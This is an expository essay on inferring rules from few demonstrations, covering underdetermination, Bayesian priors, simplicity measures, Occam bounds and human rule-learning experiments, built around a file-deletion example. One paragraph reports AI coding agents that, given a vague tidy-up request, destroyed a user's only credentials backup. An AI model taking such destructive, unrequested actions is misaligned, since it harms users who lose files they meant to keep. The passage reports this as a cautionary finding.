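# When the simplest rule consistent with demonstrations is not the one the demonstrator meant

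## Why do a few examples fit many rules?

Learning from demonstrations means using examples of a desired behaviour to work out what to do in cases the examples don't cover. A child does this after hearing a few animals called "dog", and an AI assistant does it when a user shows it some finished cases and asks it to do the rest. A small set of examples nearly always fits more than one rule, and those rules can give different answers in new cases. Many learners, human and artificial, tend to choose the simplest rule that fits, which may not be the one the demonstrator meant.

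Philosophers of science call the underlying problem underdetermination: the evidence to hand is too thin to settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with a shopping bill. Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, yet it leaves four possible baskets that contain both fruits, from one orange and eight apples to four oranges and two apples. With rules in place of baskets the possibilities multiply. Culbertson and Kirby (2016), in *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, point out that infinitely many curves pass through any given set of points on a graph, although most people would draw the straight line if one fits. (Nelson Goodman's riddle about the made-up colour "grue" turns the same observation against induction in general.)

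Underdetermination may be permanent, if no possible evidence could settle the matter, or it may last only until better evidence arrives. In practical cases of teaching by example, it is usually temporary, since one more well-chosen example could often decide between the rules.

### Three rules for one folder

Suppose a folder holds 40 PDFs and 20 files more than a year old, and 10 files are both. A person deletes three old PDFs and tells an assistant to do the rest.

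Each deletion is a *demonstration*, an example of the wanted behaviour. In other settings a demonstration may be an input with its output, a labelled item or a recorded sequence of actions. A *candidate rule* is any rule the learner is able to consider, and this assistant considers three:

- P: delete the PDFs.
- O: delete the files over a year old.
- PO: delete the PDFs over a year old.

A *consistent rule* is a candidate rule that fits every demonstration so far. All three rules are consistent because each deleted file was both a PDF and over a year old. The *intended rule* is the one the demonstrator wants followed in new cases. A task is *underdetermined* when the demonstrations fit several rules that give different results in new cases, as they do here.

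| Files still in the folder | Number | Under P | Under O | Under PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old PDFs | 7 | delete | delete | delete |
| Recent PDFs | 30 | delete | keep | keep |
| Old files of other types | 10 | keep | delete | keep |
| Total to delete | | 37 | 17 | 7 |

The rules agree on the 7 remaining old PDFs and disagree on 40 other files. An assistant that follows P when the person meant PO destroys 30 files the person wanted to keep. The opposite mistake leaves 30 unwanted files in place, which a second request can fix.

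Real assistants face requests much like this one. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four AI coding products a loosely worded request to tidy a directory of five files: two project files, two pieces of trash, and the only backup of production credentials. A cautious agent would delete the trash and ask about the rest. Three of the four products destroyed the backup. The request was made in words, without demonstrations, but it also left unclear which files to touch. Users don't always catch such errors. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines user reports of agents damaging files. In the reports that show whether the user noticed, most users saw the harm at once, but 10% saw it only later and 8% remained unaware of it.

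A real learner would have to consider far more than three candidate rules. The deleted files might also have been the three largest, or the three that belonged to a finished project. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), a paper on software that learns photo edits from examples, describes a user who blurs some of the faces in a single photo. The edited photo captures what the user wants, but it equally fits a program that blurs every face without a smile and another that blurs everyone who is not blonde. The file example leaves out such extra rules to keep the arithmetic readable. However, if the intended rule is not among the candidates, a learner cannot find it, however carefully it chooses among them.

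### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Rules that fit the demonstrations can still differ in how believable they are, and probability theory can describe these differences. The *prior* of a rule is how probable it is before the learner takes the demonstrations into account. Its *likelihood* is how probable the demonstrations would be if that rule were the intended one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) describes this as the degree to which a hypothesis predicts the data, and calls the name unfortunate because it invites confusion with the probability of the hypothesis itself. The *posterior* is how probable the rule is after the learner takes the demonstrations into account.

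Bayes' rule connects them. In words: multiply each rule's prior by its likelihood, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. With r for a rule, D for the demonstrations and Pr for probability, the formula is

Pr(r | D) = Pr(D | r) × Pr(r) ÷ Σ [Pr(D | r′) × Pr(r′)]

where the sum in the divisor runs over all candidate rules r′. The divisor is the same for every rule, so anyone comparing just two rules can ignore it: the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors times the ratio of their likelihoods.

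Suppose the assistant gives P, O and PO a prior of one third each, and the person would have begun with the same three files whichever of these rules they meant, perhaps because the files were at the top of the list. The three deletions are then certain under each of these rules, so each rule has a likelihood of 1 and its posterior stays at one third. Under these assumptions, the demonstrations only eliminate rules that don't fit them, such as "delete the spreadsheets", which has a likelihood of 0.

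The conclusion here depends heavily on the assumption about the top of the list. In Tenenbaum's *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, the learner sees the cholesterol and insulin levels of a few healthy people and guesses the full healthy range, which is a rectangle on a chart of the two measurements. Many rectangles contain any small set of points. If the examples arise independently of the concept, every consistent rectangle has a likelihood of 1, and only the prior distinguishes them. If the examples are random samples from the healthy range, smaller consistent rectangles become more probable relative to larger ones with each new point, which Tenenbaum calls the size principle. So the same three deletions can carry more or less information depending on how the person chose them.

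The prior may be based on what people in similar situations have wanted before, or on a general preference for simplicity. Culbertson and Kirby note that a higher prior corresponds to a shorter description in a suitably designed code. Bayes' rule works with either kind of prior, but it doesn't determine which one suits the person giving the examples.

### Simplest, most probable and intended

The simplest rule that fits the examples, the rule that is probably right, and what the person wants can be three different things, though they are easy to confuse. The file example can illustrate the differences.

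If simplicity is measured by the number of conditions in a rule, P and O are tied as the simplest consistent rules, because they have one condition each and PO has two. Suppose an assistant that takes the simplest rule breaks the tie by choosing P. Suppose it also has records of ten earlier clean-ups in the same office: one removed all PDFs, three removed everything old, and six removed only old PDFs. If it uses those shares as priors, and the three deletions again have a likelihood of 1 under every rule, the posteriors are 0.1 for P, 0.3 for O and 0.6 for PO, so PO is the most probable rule. But the person intends O, because they are clearing out everything from before last year and happened to start with PDFs.

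A learner can choose a rule the demonstrator did not mean without either of them making a logical error. The simplest rule depends on the language the learner uses to express rules. The most probable rule depends on the prior and on how the demonstrations were produced, and even if the probabilities are sound, a rule with a posterior of 0.6 will be wrong four times in ten. The intended rule is a fact about the demonstrator and stays the same however the learner calculates.

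In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must state the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers classed each stated rule as "correct-intended", "correct-unintended" (it works on the demonstrations but misses the designers' idea) or "incorrect". In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that encodes each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

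Even a correct answer on a new case may not show that the solver found the intended rule. For a puzzle whose intended rule was to pick the middle colour, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the least frequent values, sorting them and taking the second smallest. This rule produced the correct grid even though it had nothing to do with the middle colour. Overall, when the models received the grids as text, about 27% of the correct answers from OpenAI's o3 were based on unintended or incorrect rules, against about 7% for people, who saw the grids as images. The human figure is less certain because the researchers could not classify roughly 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers.

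### Which further examples help

More examples help only if they rule out some of the candidate rules. In the folder, a fourth old PDF changes nothing, because all three rules cover it. The person could delete all ten old PDFs and the assistant would still have three consistent rules. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025), which studies how software can question a user about the program it should write, says a question has a "pruning power" of 0 if its answer rules out no candidates.

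Examples on which the rules disagree can eliminate some of them. If the person deletes a recent PDF, only P remains, and if they delete an old spreadsheet, only O remains. Deliberately keeping a recent PDF rules out P. With the office records as priors, the posteriors are then one third for O and two thirds for PO.

PO is harder to isolate. Every file it covers is also covered by P and O, so no number of deletions can rule out P or O. That takes two deliberate refusals, one to delete a recent PDF and one to delete an old file of another type. A refusal is easy to misread, since a file still in the folder may be one the person has not reached yet.

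Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, using sentences with two features that could each explain the label. If "The researcher is in the museum" gets an X and "The bear is in the meadow" gets a Y, the label may depend on whether the subject is human or whether the place is indoors. "The bear is in the museum" would separate the two. With one example of each label and no statement of the relevant feature, people scored about 50%, which is chance, except when the relevant feature was whether the sentence contained a negation. They then scored 100%, perhaps because they had a strong prior that negation would matter, which happened to match the task.

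If the two features in this test always vary together, twenty sentences resolve the ambiguity no better than two. If they vary independently, each new sentence has an even chance of separating them, and the chance that twenty sentences fail to do so is about one in half a million. An ideal learner would therefore perform at chance until it saw a sentence that separated the features, and perfectly after that.

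Test designers have to choose examples that distinguish between the possible rules. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games for testing rule learning, includes rules in which a character's first trait decides whether the second trait controls size or colour. A single example of a ranger who is also a berserker, with the outcome "large, crimson", fits both possibilities. The designers must also show a ranger with a different second trait before a player can tell whether that trait controls size or colour. Someone tidying a folder has no reason to choose examples this carefully, and may never have thought about the files for which the rules give different results.

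The person could state the rule instead, and a good description can replace many demonstrations. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) quantifies this for a mathematical task with five unknown quantities. To an ideal learner that has seen no demonstrations, a precise and reliable description of all five is worth about 106 demonstrations. An equally precise description of only three is worth about 3.2, because nearly all of the remaining error comes from the two quantities it leaves out. In the folder example, "Delete the old PDFs" would tell the learner which rule the person meant, but "Do the rest" wouldn't help it choose among P, O and PO.

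### Four ways to respond

*From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of software that writes programs, calls ambiguity the main obstacle to learning them from examples. A system that faces several consistent rules can respond in four ways, alone or in combination:

- It can take the simplest rule, which in the folder means P or O and requires a tie-break.
- It can read the choice of examples, and ask how likely someone who wanted all 40 PDFs gone would be to start with three old ones.
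- It can hedge, which means choosing actions that are acceptable under several consistent rules, such as deleting the 7 old PDFs and leaving the 40 disputed files alone.
- It can ask the person about a file on which the rules disagree, for instance a recent PDF.

Existing tools differ in how they handle examples that fit several programs. According to *ValiAssist* (2026), FlashFill and SMARTedit, which learn edits from a user's examples, rank the programs that fit, while Wrangler and SUGILITE use previews and confirmations to let the user resolve the ambiguity.

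## What makes a rule simple, and what does that justify?

A learner that chooses the simplest consistent rule needs a way to measure simplicity. The usual measure is *description length*, the number of symbols needed to state a rule in a given language. The language might be English, a programming language or a short list of permitted words. The choice of language can change which rule is simplest, even in an example as small as the folder.

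### A simplicity prior for the folder

Suppose the assistant's language has four symbols: the features "PDF" and "old", and the operators "and" and "or". P and O each have length 1. PO has length 3, because it uses both features and the operator "and".

A common way to turn lengths into a prior is to give each rule a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, so each extra symbol halves the weight. The weights here are 1/2 for P, 1/2 for O and 1/8 for PO, which become 44%, 44% and 11% when rescaled to add up to one. If the three deletions again have a likelihood of 1 under every rule, these figures are also the posteriors.

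So a preference for simplicity makes P four times as probable as PO, but only as probable as O. If the assistant acts on P, it has a 56% chance of following the wrong rule, even if this prior is sound.

The figures also depend on how the assistant counts. Four symbols take two bits each to write in zeros and ones, and counting bits instead of symbols lowers PO to 3%. Changing the vocabulary has a larger effect:

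| Features with a word of their own | Lengths of P, O, PO | Prior of P | Prior of O | Prior of PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "PDF", "old" | 1, 1, 3 | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| "PDF", "old", "old PDF" | 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| "old PDF", "recent PDF", "old non-PDF" | 3, 3, 1 | 17% | 17% | 67% |

All three languages can express all three rules. In the last one, P becomes "old PDF or recent PDF" and O becomes "old PDF or old non-PDF", so PO is by far the simplest rule. That vocabulary is reasonable for somebody who thinks of the folder as three piles, though it may look odd to others.

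### The shortest program

One way to try to avoid choosing a vocabulary is to allow any computer program as a description. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, in a fixed programming language that can express any computation. A short program can produce the letters "ab" repeated sixteen times, but thirty-two characters typed at random probably need a program about as long as the characters themselves. For a deletion rule, the program would take a file as input and return "delete" or "keep".

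The programming language still matters, but only up to a limit. Let K₁(s) and K₂(s) be the complexity of an object s in two such languages. According to the *invariance theorem*, there is a constant c such that

|K₁(s) − K₂(s)| ≤ c for every object s

where c depends on the two languages and not on s. The proof is short. Take the shortest program for s in the second language, and put in front of it an interpreter for that language, written in the first. The result is a program for s in the first language, and it is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction.

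For large objects the constant hardly matters, since a disagreement of a few thousand bits is negligible when the shortest program for a data set is ten million bits long. But the rules for the folder differ by two symbols, and a real interpreter can easily take thousands of bits, so the theorem allows P, O and PO to be ranked in any order. Even a constant of 10 bits could change a rule's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

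Three examples provide very little evidence to weigh against this. A rule that predicts all three deletions gains a factor of 8 over a hypothesis that gives each file a 50% chance of deletion. P, O and PO all predict the three deletions, so the examples don't favor any of them over the others.

Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be computed for every object, because some of the candidate programs run forever and no general test can identify them all. Software that looks for short rules therefore usually measures length in a small language designed for the task, so a rule's length again depends on the vocabulary chosen.

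### Green, grue and the choice of language

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how hard it is to justify calling some vocabularies more natural than others. An object is *grue* if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future time t, or if it is blue and nobody does. *Bleen* is the same with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after t.

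Grue seems more complicated than green only to someone who starts with green and blue, and so has to mention a time to define it. A speaker who started with grue and bleen would find green more complicated, because they would have to define it as "grue if first observed before t, and otherwise bleen". Banning concepts that refer to a time would not solve the problem, because good hypotheses can use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang", which can appear in good hypotheses in cosmology. The encyclopedia's entry on *Nelson Goodman* (2014) describes the problem as the need to distinguish, before learning from examples, predicates that support predictions from those that don't.

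Goodman's solution was that green is better "entrenched", meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. W. V. Quine, another American philosopher, appealed instead to people's shared sense of similarity, which evolution may have shaped. Quine thought that learning a word from examples is comparatively easy because the learner and the teacher group things in much the same way.

The shortest rule in a learner's language is a promising guess at what the demonstrator meant if the two use roughly the same categories. But a person may not categorize files the way a file system does. A file system typically records type and date in separate fields, so "old PDF" is easy to express, while "things from the project that fell through" might take a very long program, even though it is a single idea to the person who wants to delete them.

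### Why flexible hypotheses lose probability

Even if everyone agrees on a language, it isn't obvious why a simpler hypothesis should be a better guide to new cases. One argument comes from Bayes' rule and doesn't require a prior that favors simple hypotheses.

Two hypotheses could explain why the person with the folder deleted three old PDFs. Under the fixed hypothesis, they delete every old PDF. Under the flexible one, they decide file by file and are equally likely to delete or keep each one. The fixed hypothesis gives the three deletions a probability of 1. The flexible hypothesis gives them a probability of 1/8, because they are one of eight equally likely patterns of decisions. If the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, the fixed one is now eight times as probable as the flexible one. After ten such deletions, it would be 1,024 times as probable.

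The penalty arises because the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one, so a hypothesis that could fit many outcomes assigns less probability to each. It depends on flexibility rather than length, so a long rule with nothing left to adjust incurs no penalty. P, O and PO are all fixed in this way, and each gives the observed deletions a probability of 1, so the argument doesn't help to choose among them. It could do so only if the choice of files depended on the rule, as it does under Tenenbaum's size principle.

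### The Occam bound

Another argument comes from machine learning theory. Blumer and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, showed that any efficient method of finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations is also an efficient learning method, meaning that the hypothesis it finds will probably be approximately correct about new cases.

Kearns and Vazirani (1994) set out the core of the proof in a few lines in *Occam's Razor*, a textbook chapter. Let |H| be the number of candidate rules, m the number of examples, ε the highest acceptable error rate, and δ the highest acceptable chance of failure. A rule is bad if it gets more than a fraction ε of cases wrong.

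1. A particular bad rule fits one random example with a probability of at most 1 − ε. It fits m independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m.
2. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m.
3. If that number is no more than δ, a rule that fits all the examples is, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, not a bad one. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), it is enough to have

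m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

With about a million candidate rules (2 to the 20th), an error rate of 10% and 95% confidence, this comes to (13.9 + 3.0) ÷ 0.1, or about 169 examples. Description length affects this number through |H|, because each extra bit that a rule may use doubles the number of possible rules. Each doubling adds about seven examples at this error rate.

Three examples therefore guarantee very little. With a million candidate rules, by the inequality in step 2, the learner can be 95% confident only that its rule is wrong on at most 99.6% of new cases. Even if P, O and PO are the only candidates, this bound is about 75%, and lowering it to 10% would take 41 examples by the formula.

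The difficulty also appears if we treat learning as compression, as Kearns and Vazirani do. A table that stores every example fits the data perfectly but has no predictive power. A rule is informative if it is much shorter than the list of labels it reproduces. The labels for the folder are "delete, delete, delete", which take three bits. At two bits per symbol, P takes two bits, which saves one, and PO takes four, which is one more than the list it is supposed to compress.

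### Few rules or simple rules?

The only property of the candidate rules that the proof uses is their number. The computer scientist Judea Pearl pointed this out in 1978. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) quotes his remark that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis" and that an arbitrary set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results.

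Shalizi's *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) makes the point with a deliberately absurd set of rules. It numbers all possible rules in order and, given n data points, keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m no larger than n. For m = 3, that number is already about 7.6 trillion, so most of these rules must be extremely long programs. But there are only about n/ln(n) of them, so one that fits all the data comes with the same kind of guarantee as a short rule.

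In 2020 the philosopher Daniel Herrmann went further and proposed an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that this algorithm is not well defined, because a class of hypotheses may have infinitely many representations, in which case none is the most complex. They also identify an advantage of starting with short rules. Any guarantee of this kind requires the candidates to include a rule that works. A learner that knows nothing about its target can start with the shortest rules and keep raising the length limit until the target is included, but it can't do this with an arbitrary collection of complex rules. They still agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simpler rules are more likely to be true, and they regard the preference for short rules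 as a practical way to organise a search.

### Simplicity as a means to an end

Sterkenburg accepts that the theory provides no useful account of a single rule's simplicity, and instead defends a preference for simple *classes* of rules. The measure of a class's simplicity is its *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. The class containing P, O and PO has a VC dimension of 1. Its rules can label a recent PDF either "delete" or "keep", but labelling two files in every possible way would take four rules, and the class has only three. Rewriting the rules in a different language doesn't change the VC dimension, so this measure avoids the problem that grue creates for description length.

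VC dimension can disagree with ordinary ideas of simplicity. Sine curves with one adjustable number look like a simple class, but their VC dimension is infinite. Any number of points can be placed so that, for every way of splitting them into two groups, some curve in the class separates the groups.

A sequel, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026), considers classes of rules that are too rich for the basic guarantee. The learner divides such a class in advance into a sequence of smaller classes. It then picks the rule with the lowest sum of its error on the examples and a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the smaller class it belongs to. This method bounds how much worse the chosen rule may be than the best one available, and gives some assurance that error on the examples is a fair indication of error on new cases.

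The argument is that simplicity is a means to these guarantees, so anyone who wants them has a reason to accept a somewhat worse fit in exchange for simplicity. Sterkenburg concedes that the mathematics doesn't quite rule out some other method with similar guarantees.

This argument doesn't assume that the truth is simple. The learner can gain a lot if a good rule appears early in the sequence, and loses little if it doesn't. Sterkenburg considers 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best rule is in the 25th class, the bound on the extra error is about half what it would be without dividing the rules into classes. If the best rule appears only in the 100th, the bound is about 2% worse, by the same formula. A poor choice of sequence will also probably show, because the selected rule will fit badly or come from a very late class.

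John Norton, a philosopher of science, holds that appeals to simplicity merely stand in for background facts. In his view, short descriptions are a good guide only if somebody chose the language so that truths have short descriptions. Sterkenburg grants that the guarantees are stronger when the sequence suits the subject, but argues that the strategy is sensible even for a learner who isn't sure that it does. His argument seems right for the calculation with 100 classes, which covers samples of 10,000 to 50,000 examples. Norton's objection has much more force with three deletions, because every candidate fits perfectly. The ordering alone then decides which rule the learner takes, and a bad ordering produces no visible errors.

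### Does any of this reach intent?

The guarantees apply to new cases that arise in the same way as the examples. All three of the person's examples were old PDFs, and if every future case were one too, it wouldn't matter which of the three rules the assistant chose. But the assistant has to handle the rest of the folder, and if the person meant PO, P gives the wrong answer for 30 of the 47 remaining files (64%).

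The three deleted files are very unlikely to be a random sample from the folder, as the sampling assumption requires. The folder originally held 50 files that were PDFs, old or both, and 10 of them were old PDFs. If the person had picked three of those 50 at random, the chance that all three would be old PDFs is about 0.6%, whichever rule the person had in mind. People who demonstrate a task will often break the sampling assumption, because they start with whatever is nearest or most obvious.

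The guarantees also count every error equally. Sterkenburg's earlier paper lists this among the modelling choices that have to match the learner's real goals, and for the folder it doesn't. An error rate of 10% on 47 files is about five files, and destroying five wanted files is much worse than leaving five unwanted ones in place. Weighing errors by the harm they do may even give the assistant a reason not to commit to a single rule.

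The mathematics does not imply that a person's rule is short in the machine's language. Keinath-Esmail and Louis cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which a learner biased towards simplicity does no better than random guessing when averaged uniformly over all possible targets. Simplicity can indicate what a person meant only if people tend to want rules that are short in that language, which has to be tested in experiments on people.

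A designer could also fit the language to the people who will use it. The most efficient code gives each item a length equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. If the priors came from the office's clean-up records, PO would have a length of 0.7 bits, O 1.7 bits and P 3.3 bits. PO would then be the shortest rule only because the office had wanted it most often, so the reason to prefer it would come entirely from the records.

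## Do people choose the simplest rule that fits?

Psychologists have mostly studied whether people settle on the shortest rule that fits the examples they see, rather than which rules people want.

Early work measured how fast people learn. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins had people sort eight objects into two groups of four. The objects differed in three features, each with two possible values. People learned fastest when a single feature decided the group, and slowest when they more or less had to memorise each object. In 2000 Jacob Feldman extended the finding to many more concepts and reported that difficulty rises with the length of the shortest logical formula for the concept.

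Speed of learning doesn't reveal how people choose between rules, because in most of these experiments only one short rule fitted the examples.

### Two rules at once

Abriola, Tano and colleagues (2021), in *A logical framework to study concept-learning biases*, built tasks in which two rules fit the same examples. Their 100 online participants saw boxes that each contained six symbols. Every symbol came from a pair, such as a plus sign or a cross, so there were 64 possible boxes. Green borders marked boxes that belonged to a group, and red borders marked boxes that did not. Each participant did six tasks, each with three stages:

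1. The participant studied boxes on which the two rules agreed. Green boxes satisfied both rules and red boxes satisfied neither.
2. The participant sorted the same boxes without their coloured borders, and repeated this until there were no mistakes.
3. The participant saw new boxes on which the rules disagreed, and picked the ones that belonged. These choices showed which rule they had learned.

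In the folder case, the three deleted files correspond to the green boxes, and the 40 disputed files to the new boxes in the last stage. The participants also saw red boxes, which would correspond to files marked to keep, but the person with the folder has not marked any yet.

In three of the tasks, one rule had length 3 and the other had length 15, counting features and operators much as in the folder example. A short rule might be "has symbol A and symbol B". The long rule was roughly "if the box has C, it must have both D and E or neither; if it lacks C, it must have at least one of D and E". Of 300 responses, 280 followed the short rule, 2 followed the long one and 18 followed neither.

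This shows that people don't choose at random among the rules that fit, but it is little evidence of how they choose between rules of similar length. If each extra symbol halves a rule's weight, as in the simplicity prior for the folder, the short rule should be 4,096 times as probable as the long one. A much weaker preference would have produced nearly the same responses. Odds of 140 to 1, spread evenly over the twelve extra symbols, come to a factor of about 1.5 per symbol, which would make P only 2.3 times as probable as PO instead of four times. Even that estimate depends heavily on two responses.

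Abriola and colleagues included the long rules to steer people towards the short ones, and left rules of similar length to future work. Participants could also stop searching as soon as they had a rule that sorted the boxes correctly. Many may never have thought of the long rule, let alone compared it with the short one.

Another task compared an "and" rule with an "or" rule, both of length 3. Of the 100 participants, 77 followed the "and" rule, 11 followed the "or" rule and 12 followed neither. Nine of the 77 wrote explanations suggesting that they had found a rule for the red boxes and reversed it, which turns an "and" into an "or". Counting all nine as "or" followers would still leave 68 people following "and" and 20 following "or".

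Description length can't explain this preference, because the two rules are equally long. In the folder example, "delete anything that is a PDF or old" also fits the three deletions and is as long as PO. The result suggests that most people would think of PO first.

The last task resembles the choice between P and PO more closely. Two "and" rules of length 3 fitted the examples, each using its own pair of symbols, so the green boxes had all four symbols in common. Longer rules that required three or four of those symbols also fitted. Several participants used all four, which gives a rule of length 7 when one of length 3 would have been enough. The researchers conclude that people tend to use every available feature when there are only a few. PO also uses both of the properties that the deleted files share, so some people who saw the three deletions might choose it even though P and O are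 shorter.

The same task tested whether people reuse features. Just beforehand, nearly everyone had solved a different problem using one of the two pairs of symbols. The researchers scored each person 1 for using only that pair, 0 for using only the other pair, or a value in between for a mixture. Choosing at random among the possible sets of symbols would average 0.5, and the 89 people in the analysis averaged 0.68. The group for whom reuse had helped earlier in the session averaged 0.74, and the other group averaged 0.62. It is less clear that reuse saves time, because the time difference became significant only after the researchers removed five outliers.

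This looks like a version of Goodman's entrenchment that develops over minutes instead of generations. Someone who sorted files by date yesterday may look for a rule about dates today, even if a shorter rule also fits.

### Do people penalise flexibility?

Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, measured how strongly people react to a hypothesis's flexibility rather than its length. Each participant saw ten red dots and two black shapes. The instructions described the dots as seeds from a flower in one of two flower beds, and the participant had to say which bed.

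In one version, one bed was a single point and the other was a line. If the dots are equally far from both, the point is the more likely source, because a flower at most positions on the line would have dropped its seeds somewhere else. Statistical theory gives the exact size of this penalty on the line, and of three other penalties that depend on the shapes. The researchers compared these with the penalties implied by people's choices. A sensitivity of 1 means that people penalised complexity exactly as much as the theory prescribes, and 0 means that they considered only the distance to the dots.

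| What makes a shape more complex | Sensitivity when asked which bed the seeds came from | Sensitivity when asked which shape is closest |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality: it is a line instead of a point | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Boundary: the best-fitting position is at its end | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Volume: it is longer | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Robustness: how it curves near the best-fitting position | 2.21 | 2.27 |
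| *Ideal value* | *1* | *0* |

The 202 people in the first experiment reacted to dimensionality (the difference between a point and a line) an estimated 4.66 times as strongly as they should have, and hardly reacted to length. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard deviation of about 1. People whose sensitivity to dimensionality was further from the ideal tended to give fewer correct answers.

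In the second experiment, the researchers told 201 other people to choose the shape closest to the middle of the dots. Complexity is irrelevant to that task, and neural networks trained on it learned to ignore complexity almost entirely. People still favoured the simpler shape, which made them somewhat less accurate. They are unlikely to have picked up the habit during the experiment. In the original task, applying the ideal penalties for complexity would have given a participant only about five more correct answers over the whole session, and feedback came only after every 100 trials.

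An eLife reviewer of *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* was not sure that sensitivity to these quantities means that people prefer simpler shapes, and pointed out that the experiments used only four pairs of shapes. The researchers replied that people leaned towards the simpler shape even when the dots were equally far from both. They added that two of the four penalties change with the position of the dots, so the trials covered more variety than the number of pairs suggests. They agreed that a broader range of shapes would be worth testing.

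Another reviewer doubted that people could calculate such penalties on the fly. The researchers had suggested that people may give most weight to the features that are easiest to assess, and a point is easy to tell from a line. This explanation works less well for volume, which people mostly ignored. Volume in this task depends only on the length of the line, as the researchers mention in their reply, and length is also easy to see.

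These penalties don't separate P, O and PO, which are all fixed rules. The second experiment is more relevant to the folder, since it suggests people may favour a simple answer even when told to judge by something else.

### Simple in which language?

Unlike the boxes and flower beds, most real tasks don't come with an obvious vocabulary. Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) tested 389 people on 100 rules that turn one list of numbers into another (*Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*). Participants had up to eleven trials per rule. In each trial they saw a list, typed a prediction and then saw the correct output. Average accuracy for a rule ranged from 4% to 87%.

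One rule repeated each element of a list, turning 1, 3, 9, 7 into 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7. Nearly all participants found it within three examples, although it is not especially simple when written in basic operations such as "first element" and "rest of the list", because the program has to call itself repeatedly. Another rule turned 7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6 into 0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3 by taking the third, second and first elements, inserting the number 4, and then appending the fifth and seventh elements. About half of the participants never found it.

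Rule and colleagues propose that people have both basic operations and metaprimitives, which are ways of transforming a draft rule. A learner can begin by memorising the examples, then line them up and replace whatever differs between them with a variable. The duplication rule takes only a few such steps, because most of its structure is already visible in the examples.

The researchers built a computer model that searches for sequences of these steps. For 83% of its best hypotheses, the sequence of steps was at least as simple as the program it produced. The model matched human learning with far less searching than competing models needed. It did much worse when the researchers limited it to counting the complexity of either the steps or the finished program, so a single measure of length does not seem to be enough.

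The model never made a correct prediction for twelve of the rules. All twelve involve recursion (a procedure that calls itself), and the model had no suitable metaprimitive for eleven of them. Some of these rules are easy for people, whose accuracy was well above 50% for reversing a list, adding up its elements and finding the largest one. Reversing a list is a single idea to a person, but the model had to assemble it from parts. Training in programming doesn't seem to explain people's success. Of the participants who described their experience, 58% had never programmed, and they scored 49% on average, compared with 53% for those with substantial experience.

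There is a risk of circularity, because a researcher who can freely add operations to the language can make almost any rule that people find easy short to write in it. In this study the same small set of operations had to account for 100 rules, which is a reasonable safeguard. But the researchers chose operations that suit lists, and they expect that different ones would give different results, so a designer could not use this language unchanged for a folder of files.

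### Wrong answers that people share

If people have similar languages and habits, they should make similar mistakes. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 260 people up to 75 coloured-grid puzzles like those Beger and colleagues used with reasoning models. Within three attempts, participants solved about 90% of the puzzles in a supervised experiment and 80% in a larger online one. Puzzles that the researchers had rated as more complex were harder to solve.

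Participants' wrong answers were often identical. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to complete a rotated pattern by adding a red segment. On their first attempt, 54 people drew the correct grid, while 71 drew one of three incorrect grids. Participants usually reached these shared wrong answers as directly as others reached the correct one, so carelessness is not a good explanation.

Such agreement would help a learner if the demonstrator shared everyone else's leanings. But the puzzle's designer was also a person, and more people converged on a different idea than on the designer's. Feedback helped somewhat. Across all the puzzles, accuracy rose by about 13% on the second attempt, after participants learned that their first was wrong.

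Ahn and colleagues add that some of the shared rules were not strictly consistent with the examples. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) more directly observed people settling for such a rule in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, using a task that goes back to Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. Their 207 participants sorted drawings of bugs into "good" and "bad". A single feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs.

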